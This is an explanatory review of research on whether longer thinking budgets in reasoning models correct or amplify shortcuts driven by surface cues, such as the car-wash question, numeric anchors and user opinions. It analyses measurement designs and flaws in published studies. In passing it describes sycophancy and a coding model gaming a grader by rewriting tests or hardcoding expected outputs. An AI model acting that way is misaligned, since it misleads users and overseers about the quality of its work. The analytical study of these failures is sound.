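# Do Longer Thinking Budgets Correct or Amplify Shortcuts in Reasoning Models?

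## What are thinking budgets, shortcuts and surface cues?

A large language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Until 2024, most chat models began their answer immediately. OpenAI's o1, released that year, and DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, write out their working before they reply, and the leading providers now all sell models that do the same. The user or developer who sends the question can usually set how much working the model does. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, notes that more working has improved results in mathematics, coding and other tasks with checkable answers. The effect is harder to predict when the question contains a false lead, such as an irrelevant number or a statement of what the user believes. Longer working might expose the false lead, or it might produce arguments that support it.

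### Thinking mode and the trace

In thinking mode, a model writes out its reasoning, called a trace, before its answer. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that DeepSeek-R1 and related models use. Special markers open and close a block of text in which the model tries an approach, reconsiders it, goes back and checks. The model then writes a tidy solution and a final answer. Models typically learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that a checker confirms, or through further training on traces that another model wrote.

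Since the block is only text, anyone who runs the model can alter it. Ma and colleagues bypassed thinking by prefilling the block with a single sentence saying that thinking was over, and the model went straight to its solution. To impose a limit, they counted tokens and, when the model reached the limit, closed the block and inserted the words "Final Answer:". An answer forced this way comes from an interrupted trace, which may differ from a short trace that the model ended itself.

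Turning thinking off doesn't necessarily stop a model from writing out its reasoning. The model that Ma and colleagues tested still wrote solution steps when its thinking block was empty, though its outputs were two to five times shorter. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, the Indonesian edition of its guide to thinking, warns that Gemini 2.5 Flash may also include reasoning in its visible reply when thinking is disabled. A comparison of thinking on and off is therefore between responses with and without a thinking trace, and both may contain some written reasoning.

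Whether the caller sees the reasoning trace depends on the provider. *Thinking*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, shows the reasoning text arriving before the answer. OpenAI bills for reasoning tokens but does not display them. Google returns summaries on request and otherwise only the final output, according to *Gemini thinking*. A summary can leave out the sentence where a false lead entered the reasoning.

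### Three ways of setting the amount

The simplest control over thinking is an on/off switch. Qwen's "hybrid" models let the caller set it for each request, while its "thinking-only" models always think.

When a Qwen model reaches its token limit, it stops thinking and answers immediately. Other providers have treated the limit more loosely. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* sets a minimum of 1,024 tokens and calls the budget "a target rather than a strict cap", since Claude may stop well short of it. Google Cloud likewise describes the budget on Gemini 2.5 and earlier models as a soft limit.

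An effort level, such as "low" or "high", does not set a fixed number of tokens. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that Claude always thinks at "max", with no constraint on depth. At "medium" it may skip thinking for simple queries, and at "low" it skips thinking on simple tasks where speed matters most. The level affects how much the model tends to think, but the model determines the amount for each request. OpenAI's guide describes similar behavior in its own models, which use fewer tokens on simple tasks at any given level.

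Effort levels are replacing token limits. Claude models numbered 4.7 and higher reject requests that set a token budget, and Google moved to "thinking levels" with Gemini 3. Anthropic and Google have both deprecated the numeric control, according to *Reasoning*, a page in the manual for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The table combines that page with the providers' own guides as of autumn 2026, except for Qwen's, which dates from April.

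| Provider | Control on recent models | Settings | Models that always think |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effort level | From none to max, varying by model | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Anthropic | Effort level | Low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Opus 5.5, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 series |
| Google | Thinking level | Low, medium, high; a few models add minimal or xhigh | Pro models |
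| xAI | Effort level | Low, medium, high; xhigh from Grok 4.6 | Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | Effort level | None, low, high, max | None listed |
| Mistral | Effort level | None or high | None listed |
| Qwen | Switch plus token limit | On or off; a number of tokens | QwQ and the "-thinking" variants |

The shift makes experiments harder to compare. When Inspect has to convert an effort level to a number for older Claude and Gemini models, it counts "high" as 16,000 thinking tokens. OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many providers, counts it as 80% of the call's output limit, so the two agree only when that limit is 20,000. Models that always think have no thinking-free setting to serve as a baseline, so researchers must use a sibling model's. It helps to distinguish the requested budget, which is the token limit or effort level the caller asks for, from the realised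 tokens, which are the thinking tokens the model uses. A larger request does not always produce more thinking tokens.

### Surface cues and shortcuts

A surface cue is a noticeable feature of the prompt that suggests an answer without being a good reason for it. A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer in most cases and is used in place of the reasoning the question needs. Surface cues influence answers through shortcuts. Four kinds of cue recur in the research.

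In February 2026 a question spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. The short distance is the cue, and "walk if it is near" is a sound rule for cafés and letterboxes. It fails here because the car has to be at the car wash, which the question doesn't state.

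An irrelevant detail can act as a surface cue. Suppose a baker makes 40 rolls in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and six of the rolls have seeds. How many rolls did he make? The six is the cue. School exercises rarely include a number that the pupil should ignore, so the shortcut "use every number" usually works on them, but here it leads to subtracting the six and answering 59 instead of 65.

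A *numeric anchor* is a number in a question that pulls estimates toward it. For example, people might be asked whether more or less than 60% of a firm's staff will leave next year, and then asked for their own estimate. Even if the 60 was chosen arbitrarily, people who read it tend to give higher estimates than people who read a 10. The shortcut is to assume that whoever put the number in the question had relevant knowledge.

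A user's opinion can also be a surface cue. Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure the Danube is longer than the Volga. Which is longer?" The Volga is longer, but a model may defer to the user and answer the Danube. Deferring to someone who sounds confident often gives the right answer, but researchers call it sycophancy when a model does it too much.

The four cues differ in how much weight they deserve. The seeds deserve none, but distance matters a good deal to someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, and a user's opinion about rivers is some evidence if the user is a hydrologist. An experiment can therefore count a changed answer against the model only if it is designed so that the cue should make no difference. Kraishan's test questions come in two versions that contain the same decision-relevant information and differ only in the manipulation, such as an anchor or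 a change of wording from gains to losses.

An experimenter can tell that a model followed a cue if its answer changes when the cue is added or removed. A wrong answer alone is not enough, since a model that names the Danube whether or not the user voices an opinion is simply mistaken about the rivers. The better experiments therefore use paired items, two versions of a question that differ in one feature, so that the experimenter can attribute a change of answer to that feature.

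Gaming a test's grader is different from following a surface cue. A coding model told to make some tests pass games the grader if it rewrites the tests, or returns the expected values for exactly the inputs they check, instead of solving the problem. This gives it a better score than its work deserves. Following a cue usually lowers the score, and doesn't require the model to have any notion of a grader. The distinction is less clear when the prompt contains what looks like a leaked answer key, because a model might copy the key as a strategy or merely drift towards it, and the measurements below cannot show which. Li and colleagues present their own results as claims about behaviour, not about what goes on inside the model.

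### Measuring the cue effect

The cue effect is how much more often a model gives the cue's answer when the cue is present than when it is absent. At a budget $b$,

$$E(b) = P(\text{cue's answer} \mid \text{cue present}, b) - P(\text{cue's answer} \mid \text{cue absent}, b).$$

The second term subtracts errors not caused by the cue. Thinking corrects a cue effect if it moves $E$ towards zero and amplifies it if it moves $E$ away from zero. A model over-corrects when it avoids the answer a cue suggests even when that answer is right.

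As a hypothetical example, suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, once with a user's opinion attached and once without, and the user is always wrong. With thinking off, the model picks the option the user favors 50% of the time when it sees the opinion and 20% of the time when it doesn't. The other rows show three possible results at a large thinking budget.

| Setting (all figures invented) | User's option, opinion present | User's option, opinion absent | Cue effect | Accuracy, opinion present |
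|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 50% | 20% | +30 points | 50% |
| Large budget, correction | 22% | 20% | +2 points | 78% |
| Large budget, amplification | 65% | 20% | +45 points | 35% |
| Large budget, over-correction | 5% | 20% | −15 points | 95% |

Many tests report only accuracy with the opinion present, and on that measure the over-correcting model scores highest. This is because the user is always wrong in these questions, so contradicting him helps. On another 100 questions where the user is right, if the opinion affected each model as strongly as before, the over-correcting model's accuracy would fall from 80% without the opinion to 65% with it, while the correcting model's would rise from 80% to 82%. A 95% score could also come from a model that ignores opinions and makes plain errors on 5% of questions, in which case the cue effect would be exactly zero. Only the versions without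 the cue, or questions on which the cue is right, can distinguish this model from the over-correcting one.

Accuracy can also hide amplification. The table holds plain error at 20% for simplicity, but thinking often reduces it. If a large budget cut how often the model chose the user's option from 50% to 40% when the opinion was present, and from 20% to 5% when it was absent, accuracy on the questions with the opinion would rise by ten points. But the cue effect would grow from 30 to 35 points, so the model would depend more on the user's opinion.

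The sign needs watching too. A move from +30 to −15 halves the size of the effect, and a study that reported sizes alone would record it as a partial correction. Kraishan reports a signed score beside its absolute size for answers on a scale, where no single option is "the cue's answer". If $\mu_T$ is the mean option chosen with the manipulation, $\mu_C$ the mean without it, and $n$ the number of options, the score is

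$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n-1},$$

with $k$ set to 1 or −1 so that a positive score always means movement in the direction that the bias predicts for humans. To take another invented case, an anchor that shifts the average choice from option 4 to option 6 on an 11-point scale gives $s = 0.2$.

Li and colleagues build their pairs the other way round. They leave the cue in place and edit the condition that overrules it: a couch, too heavy to carry a short way on foot, becomes a lamp. Their measure is $S = p_A - p_R$, where $p_A$ is the probability of the cautious choice (drive) when the condition applies and $p_R$ the probability of the same choice when it does not. A model that always says "drive" gets every question of the car-wash type right and has $S = 0$. They also put a figure on how far ordinary accuracy flatters such a model. Rescale $S$ to run like an accuracy, as $(1+S)/2$,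 and

$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(p_R - (1 - p_A)\right).$$

The right-hand side is half the difference between the rate at which a model applies an absent condition and the rate at which it misses a present one. For the model that always drives, the first rate is 1 and the second is 0, so its perfect score overstates its paired score by 50 points. Applying an absent condition is the same as over-correction, and all ten models in the main test did it more often than they missed a present condition.

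### Two rival expectations

The more hopeful expectation, that longer thinking reduces bias, comes from psychology. Dual-process theories distinguish fast, associative judgement from slow deliberation, and attribute biases such as anchoring to fast judgement, which deliberation can override. Many discussions of reasoning models treat the trace as slow deliberation. Kraishan draws a testable prediction from this analogy, that bias should shrink as deliberation grows. In the car-wash case, the model's first impulse would be to answer "walk", and a few more lines of thought would bring up the car and correct the answer. But a model can write thousands of tokens without considering where the car is, and extra length helps only if it makes the model more likely to do so.

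The rival expectation is that $E(b)$ grows with the budget. Each new token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far, so later steps can build on a cue that enters the trace early. With more steps, the model has more chances to include the six seeded rolls in a subtraction, or to add an argument for the user's view of the Danube. The trace would then look more thorough as the answer got worse. Kraishan cites work by Turpin and colleagues, who found that a model's written explanation can rationalise an answer that came from a cue the explanation never mentions. That finding does not establish that longer reasoning does this more often, which would take an experiment that varies the budget and keeps the questions the same.

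Both expectations could be right about different cues. A longer search gives the model a better chance of finding an unstated condition, but also more opportunities to use an irrelevant detail. If a model mostly fixes its answer before the trace begins, neither expectation holds, and $E(b)$ should stay flat however long the model writes.

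## Does a larger budget make a model think longer?

A larger budget usually makes a model think somewhat longer, but by much less than the increase in budget, and for some models it makes almost no difference. Kraishan logged the thinking tokens that four reasoning models used on 30 short management decisions, each with a numbered list of options. Every call went through OpenRouter with a requested ceiling of 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 thinking tokens. The table gives the mean number of thinking tokens each model used.

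| Requested ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking variant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 never exceeded its token ceiling and stayed well below the larger ones. Raising the ceiling eightfold increased its thinking by only 42%. GPT-5.1 accepts effort levels rather than token limits, so the gateway converts each ceiling to a level, and all three ceilings produced the same amount of thinking. Nothing enforced the ceiling for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. At the 1,024 setting, 79% of DeepSeek-R1's calls and 52% of Qwen3's exceeded it, and both models thought for more than 1,000 tokens even when the ceiling was zero.

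GPT-5.1 shows how a requested budget can mislead. It was tested at four ceilings, but it either did not think or thought for about 117 tokens. If its answers were the same at all three positive ceilings, that would not show how longer thinking affects them, because the model never thought for longer. Kraishan therefore measures bias against the number of thinking tokens actually used. The same doubt applies to *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026), which reports almost no change in bias between requested budgets of 256 and 16,384 tokens for four models. Extra thinking may have had no effect, or the models may have done little of it.

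Asking for a certain length in the prompt gives even less control. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, told Qwen3-8B how many thinking tokens to use on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Requests for 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens produced averages of 433, 667 and 735. The model overshot the small targets and undershot the large one, which suggests that it mostly wrote as much as the problem seemed to need. A larger Qwen3 model also followed the targets only loosely, averaging 397, 479 and 565 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed in either model, but these problems are easy for both, so more thinking had little room to improve it.

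A larger token budget may not make a model think longer, partly because models are bad at counting their own tokens. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces and gave it token limits in the prompt. The model stayed within the limit in only 40% of their test runs, even after training that included such limits. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model took fewer but longer steps, so the total length barely changed. Telling the model to think for a short or a long time did change the length, though they tried only those two settings.

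### Forcing a trace to be shorter or longer

To set the length themselves, researchers use budget forcing, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced and Ma and colleagues adapted for their cut-offs. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one way to close the thinking block at the limit, which is to set the score of every token except the closing marker to minus infinity so that the model can only produce that marker.

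Forcing a model to stop thinking early can greatly reduce its accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance*, tested forced cuts on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Qwen3-8B solved 22 when it could think freely, at a mean of 13,660 tokens. It solved 13 when forced cuts brought the mean down to about 4,000, and 10 with no thinking. A smaller model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces solved 11 with free thinking, 7 with none and only 5 with forced cuts at about 2,000 tokens. It solved 10 at almost the same mean length with a gentler method, in which a small predictor estimates how much thinking remains and steers the model's word choices towards finishing in time. Counts from 30 problems are noisy, but these suggest that a forced cut lowers accuracy by interrupting the model as well as by shortening its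 thinking.

Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, looked at what happens when a trace runs into its limit. They gave Qwen3-8B a cap of 512 tokens, covering the trace and the answer together, on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. About 37.4% of the responses stopped before the cap, and 99.0% of those were correct. Only 31.8% of the truncated responses were. Accuracy at a cap of $b$ tokens is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often each case occurs:

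$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t,$$

where $F(b)$ is the share of responses that finish within the cap, $\alpha_c$ is the accuracy of those responses and $\alpha_t$ is the accuracy of the truncated ones. At 512 tokens this gives 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. With thinking off, the same model scored 93.1% under the same cap and used only 152 tokens on average.

The gap between 99.0% and 31.8% is partly due to difficulty rather than truncation, because the problems that a model finishes quickly tend to be easier. But difficulty can explain only a small part of it. Even if the model with thinking off had solved every problem on which the thinking trace finished in time, it would have had to solve 89% of the others to reach 93.1% overall. So thinking mode got 31.8% on a group of problems of which the model could solve at least 89% without thinking. Ma and colleagues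 found a similar reversal on harder problems from the 2023 AMC, another American competition, where their model scored 28.9% with thinking and 51.3% without on a budget of 700 tokens.

Part of the accuracy loss under a token cap occurs because the reasoning leaves no room for the answer. Nie and colleagues took 106 hard problems from MATH-500, a set of competition questions, on which every trace had hit a 1,024-token cap shared by the reasoning and the answer. They passed the unfinished traces to a second call of the same model, with thinking off and a separate token budget for the answer, and accuracy rose from 10.4% to 35.8%. The unfinished reasoning was useful, but the shared cap had kept the model from using it.

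Measured accuracy also depends on how answers are extracted. A truncated response often contains no stated answer, so Nie and colleagues' program looks for other clues and, failing that, takes the last number in the text. Without these fallbacks, accuracy at 512 tokens fell from 56.9% to below 6%, a drop so large that the fallbacks must also have extracted most of the answers from responses that finished. In a separate test, Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B outputs with three extraction rules and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. In a study of anchors, a last-number rule could create a false anchoring effect. If a trace stops just after repeating an anchor of 60, the program records an estimate of 60, although the model never gave one.

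The same cap also interrupts some models far more than others. Nie and colleagues found that a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model finished 0.7% of its traces within 512 tokens, compared with 37.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The larger model scored 18.4% at that cap. Even at 4,096 tokens, it scored 87.5% with thinking and 98.0% without. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that the uncapped traces of six other models had mean lengths from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Models with shorter traces generally lost less accuracy under tight caps. Two models under the same cap may therefore differ mainly in how often the cap cuts them off.

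Budget forcing can also push a model past the point where it would have stopped. When the model tries to close its thinking block, the software replaces the closing marker with the word "Wait". In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rechecks after "Wait" is added and finds three. Extending the thinking this way raised their model's score on the AIME problems from 15 to 17 out of 30. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and replacing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

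The added word itself affects accuracy. When Muennighoff and colleagues blocked the end-of-thinking marker twice and added nothing, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. When they added "Wait", it stayed at 93.0%. "Wait" implies that something may be wrong, so an extended trace combines extra thinking with a hint to doubt the last conclusion. In an experiment on surface cues, that hint might help a model that has just followed the user's mistaken opinion, but it might also make one that has correctly rejected the opinion doubt its answer.

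Papers also define "budget" differently, so a budget of 4,096 tokens can mean at most, at least or exactly 4,096 tokens. Kraishan's budgets are maximums. In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025), a budget is a minimum, and the software adds "Wait" until the trace is long enough. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses one procedure that adds "Wait" a set number of times and another that continues to an exact token count.

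### Why long traces and wrong answers go together

When a model's thinking length is not fixed, its incorrect answers tend to have longer traces. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports this pattern on three sets of mathematics problems. It also reports that traces got longer as problems got harder, which suggests that difficulty may cause both the longer thinking and the errors. If so, stopping the model earlier would not remove the cause of its errors.

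*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) tested ten reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. Shorter traces were more often correct even among answers to the same question, so question difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that the effect of length depends on the question. Length hardly mattered on questions that the model nearly always or almost never solved. On questions it sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or just below the average length of a correct trace, and it fell for much longer or much shorter traces.

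Even within one question, though, some runs start badly. Suppose that a model starts well in half its runs, writes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. In the other half it makes a wrong turn, notices it and writes 4,000 tokens to recover. If it had stopped at 1,000 tokens in these runs it would have been right 10% of the time, and the extra thinking raises that to 30%. The longer runs are right far less often (30% against 90%), although the extra tokens helped in every one of them. (All these figures are invented.)

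Muennighoff and colleagues produced this reversal with a real model. For each AIME problem, they drew samples until one fell under a given length, then raised the limit and repeated this. Accuracy fell as the limit rose. When they instead used budget forcing to control how long the same model thought on the same 30 problems, accuracy rose with length. They suggest that short traces tend to come from runs that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. In one problem they inspected, the model went straight to the correct approach under a limit of 4,000 tokens but backtracked a lot under a limit of 8,000. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* is consistent with this explanation, since it found that the share of failed steps in a trace predicted errors better than the trace's length did.

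A surface cue can itself make a trace longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that models wrote longer traces on simple counting questions when the prompt contained more distracting material. If a researcher pools questions with and without a cue and sorts the runs by length, the cue will be more common among the long runs. It will then seem to have a stronger effect in longer traces, even if length doesn't change its effect.

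### What each design leaves uncontrolled

Forcing a cap on a single model's thinking deals with reverse causation most directly. The weights and questions stay the same and the researcher chooses the limit, so a bad start cannot explain why one condition allows more thinking than another. But the cap changes only the traces that would have exceeded it, mostly on harder questions, and it adds the effects of interruption and answer extraction. It also requires control over the text inside the thinking block, so Ma and colleagues could not test closed models this way.

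In *Mid-Think*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a version that adapts to each question. They let the model finish its trace, then cut it to the first 10%, 20% and so on up to 60%, and ask for an answer from each part. Because the parts come from one trace, researchers could use this method to find where in the trace a cue starts to affect the answer. But it does not show what the model would have written if it had planned to be brief.

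A softer alternative is to vary the request and group the results by what was requested. Gema and colleagues combined phrases such as "think harder" and "ultrathink" with a token limit for Claude and open-weight models, and used the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's models. The requested budget had a modest link to the actual length, but it was enough to produce differences. Because they ran the same questions at every budget and plotted the average result against the average length, a bad start could not affect which group a run fell into. This method does not control for wording, since a prompt that says "ultrathink" may change how a model reasons as well as how long.

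To avoid that, Gema and colleagues also collected five answers to each question without mentioning a budget, and ranked them from shortest to longest. This keeps the question and the prompt fixed but does not control for bad starts. The two designs sometimes give different results. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on some of the counting questions fell steeply with length in the ranked samples, but not when the researchers set the budget. A decline that appears only in ranked samples may therefore reflect bad starts.

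Using realised tokens does not always solve the problem either. Kraishan relates bias to realised tokens separately for each question. For Claude Haiku 4.5, most of the variation in tokens came from the ceiling the researcher set. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the ceiling had little effect and most of the variation came from the models themselves, so the analysis has much the same weakness as ranking samples by length.

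A researcher can also turn thinking on and off in the same model. This provides a condition with no thinking tokens, without interrupting the model or sorting responses by length, but the switch changes more than the number of tokens. Yang and colleagues found that much of the switch's effect came from the word "Okay", with which Qwen3-8B's traces usually begin. On the AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, the model scored 21.3% with thinking off and 71.6% with it on. When they removed the thinking markers and started the response with "Okay", it scored 72.7%. For another model, whose training traces began with "We need", the word "We" had this effect instead. The switch therefore seems to trigger a learned style in which the model repeatedly stops to check itself, and comparing on and off cannot separate the effect of that style from the effect of length.

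It also gives only two data points, so it cannot show whether 8,000 tokens do more than 500. DeepSeek-R1 always thinks, so Kraishan had to take the no-thinking result from DeepSeek-V3, and any difference between the two results may come from the models' different weights rather than from thinking.

### Judging a claimed budget effect

1. Did the number of thinking tokens actually rise with the budget, and by how much?
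2. Was the budget a ceiling, a minimum, an exact length, an effort level or a sentence in the prompt?
3. How many traces hit the limit, and how did the scoring program find an answer in them?
4. Were the model's weights and the questions the same at every budget?
5. If the claim rests on sorting runs by length, does it also hold when the researcher sets the length?
6. Did the model also answer each question without the cue at every budget?

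## Does thinking help when the obvious answer ignores an unstated condition?

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, which contains the main experiment on this question, reports that thinking made models worse. Li, Krishnan and Padman gave four models everyday scenarios like the car-wash question and varied their thinking budgets. When the models thought, they recommended driving even when nobody needed the car, but they did not fall for the short distance more often. That would be over-correction, but details of the experiment cast doubt on whether thinking caused it. A later test of the same four models, in the revised version of *The Model Says Walk*, found far less over-correction. That paper's five authors include Li, Krishnan and Padman.

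### How distance affects the answer before any thinking

Most models get the car-wash question wrong. Li and colleagues cite a test by the company Opper AI in which only five of 53 models answered it correctly across repeated trials. To find out why, they measured what seven open-weight models preferred before they could write any reasoning. They placed "Final:" at the start of the reply and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is

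$$s = \ln \frac{P(\text{walk})}{P(\text{drive})},$$

so a positive score favours walking. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

In all seven models, the car-wash score fell with distance along much the same curve as the coffee-shop score (correlations ran from 0.80 to 0.97), but was lower by a roughly constant amount. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score would instead be negative and hardly change with distance. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored +13.8 for coffee 10 metres away and +5.0 for a car wash at the same distance, so the condition greatly weakened its preference for walking but did not reverse it. It switched to driving at 200 metres for the car wash and at one kilometre for the coffee.

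GPT-OSS-120B was the only model that preferred to drive to a car wash 100 metres away. However, it only slightly preferred walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so even a small effect from the unstated condition was enough to change its answer. Like the other models, it weighed distance against the condition, but it got the question right because it gave distance less weight.

Li and colleagues also built a broad test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), with 142 scenarios that have an unstated condition. Fourteen models answered 84.2% of these correctly on average. They did worst on scenarios where an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash, with 61.5% correct, against 82% to 93% for the other kinds of condition. On 19 scenarios written with three strengths of cue, such as a car wash 50 metres, a ten-minute walk or two miles away, accuracy rose from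 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue weakened.

Thinking could still help, because the condition already affects the answer and a trace that mentions it might strengthen that effect enough to change the answer. Qwen3-32B provides weak evidence for this. It preferred walking on all 18 prompts when it had to choose immediately, but answered 54% of HOB's object-at-the-destination scenarios correctly when it could write a full reply. The two tests used different questions, though, so writing may not explain the improvement.

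### Four versions of each scenario

Li, Krishnan and Padman used four versions of each of 100 scenarios to detect models that always recommend driving. The table illustrates the four versions with the car wash. I invented the added sentences in the last two rows.

| Version | What changes | Car-wash example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Nothing: the condition applies but goes unstated | I want to get my car washed. The car wash is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Drive |
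| Removed | The cue stays, but the condition no longer applies | I want to buy a gift card at the car wash, which is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive? | Walk |
| Explicit | The Active version plus a sentence that states the condition | "The car has to be there to be washed." | Drive |
| Salience control | The Active version plus a neutral sentence of similar length | "The car wash has a sign by the road." | Drive |

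Comparing the last two versions separates the effect of reading the condition from the effect of reading one more sentence. Qwen3-14B got 94% of the Explicit versions right and 69% of the salience controls, so the content of the sentence helped it. Gemini 3 Pro got 91% and 89%, so stating the condition hardly mattered for that model.

The Conservative Bias Index compares accuracy on the Active and Removed versions:

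$$\text{CBI} = \text{Acc}_{\text{Active}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{Removed}}.$$

A positive index means a model applies the condition where it doesn't hold more often than it misses it where it does. A model that always drives scores +1, and one that always walks scores −1. With their thinking settings unchanged, seven of 14 models scored between +0.13 and +0.29, five were within 0.10 of zero, and two (both GPT-OSS models) were clearly negative.

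An index of zero does not mean that a model is any good, since a perfect model and one that tosses a coin both score zero. If every answer is one of the two options, and $p_A$ and $p_R$ are the rates at which the model picks the cautious option in the Active and Removed versions, then

$$\text{CBI} = p_A + p_R - 1.$$

The selectivity score from *The Model Says Walk*, $S = p_A - p_R$, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a coin flip. The budget results look quite different when both scores are considered.

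### The budget sweep

Li, Krishnan and Padman requested 256, 1,024, 4,096 and 16,384 thinking tokens from each of four models and ran every version of the 100 scenarios four times per budget. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on the Active versions, then on the Removed versions.

| Model | No budget requested | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.04 | 0.87 / 0.01 | 0.87 / 0.03 | 0.87 / −0.02 |
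| GPT-5.4 | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.78 / 0.21 | 0.81 / 0.17 | 0.79 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.22 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.84 / 0.19 | 0.87 / 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.17 | 0.86 / 0.19 | 0.84 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.20 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest index at every budget. With no budget requested, it got 89% of the Active versions and 60% of the Removed versions right, for an index of +0.28. With a requested budget of 256 tokens, it still got 89% of the Active versions right but only 4% of the Removed ones, out of 400 answers to each, and the index rose to +0.85. At that budget, it behaved almost like a model that always picks the cautious option.

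If thinking had made Claude rely more on the short distance, it would have recommended walking more often, which would have lowered its accuracy on the Active versions and raised it on the Removed ones. Instead, it recommended walking less often, even where walking was the right answer. An experiment with only Active versions would not have shown this, because accuracy there changed by at most two points.

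The size of the budget made little difference. Claude's index was +0.85 at 256 tokens and +0.89 at 16,384, and the other three models' indexes changed just as little. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that thinking mode itself creates the bias and that extra tokens add nothing. They also claim that extra compute does not change which items are affected, but averages like these cannot establish that.

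With no budget requested, the four models had selectivity scores between 0.49 and 0.69, so the condition made a large difference to their answers. At 256 tokens, the scores were −0.07 for Claude, −0.01 for GPT-5.4, 0.00 for DeepSeek-R1 and +0.09 for Gemini. If these scores reflect the effect of thinking, the models became about as likely to recommend driving for a gift card as for a wash. Such a similar drop across models from four companies is a reason to check whether anything besides thinking had changed.

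### What else changed between the runs

Something other than thinking must have raised DeepSeek-R1's index from +0.09 to +0.66. The model has no budget setting, according to the paper's appendix, so the requested number had no effect on it. It also writes a trace on every run, including those with no budget requested, so all five of its results in the table come from the same model thinking in the same way. Google's Pro models always think too, so the same objection probably applies to Gemini.

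The appendix also shows that the sweep tested fewer budgets than the table suggests. Claude's minimum budget is 1,024 tokens, so the software raised the 256-token request to 1,024, the same as Claude's second budget. GPT-5.4 takes one of three effort levels, so at least two of its four budgets were the same. If DeepSeek-R1's four budgets count as one, the 16 combinations of model and budget contain at most 11 different settings.

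The duplicate settings give a rough idea of the noise. DeepSeek-R1's index varied between +0.64 and +0.67 across four identical settings. GPT-5.4's varied between +0.57 and +0.64, but at least two of its settings were identical, so a difference of that size is weak evidence that effort changes the index.

Li, Krishnan and Padman don't report how many thinking tokens the models used. Even the budgets that differed may therefore have produced traces of similar length, as most of the budgets in Kraishan's logs did.

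The results table also lists Claude's accuracy on the Removed versions at 16,384 tokens as −0.02, which is impossible. Subtracting its index of 0.89 from its Active accuracy of 0.87 gives exactly this number, so the column may have been calculated by subtraction instead of by counting correct answers. According to the text, the index varies by at most 0.05 across budgets, but in the table it varies by 0.06 for Claude and 0.07 for GPT-5.4. These errors are too small to explain the collapse, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact values.

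### Prompts that were meant to repair the fault

The same paper tested four prompts on ten models. One asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions the goal requires, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. The fourth asked it to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and then check whether its answer would still work.

None of the prompts repaired the fault in any of the ten models. On average they raised accuracy on the Active versions by one to four points and lowered it on the Removed versions by 42 to 48 points. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute this to all four prompts making the models mention the condition more often, in 84% to 96% of replies, up from 30% to 50%. Models that mentioned it tended to choose the cautious option whether or not the condition applied. But their test counts any reply that shares at least two words with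 a description of the condition as a mention. A reply such as "you don't need the car at the car wash to buy a gift card" could therefore count, even though it uses the condition correctly.

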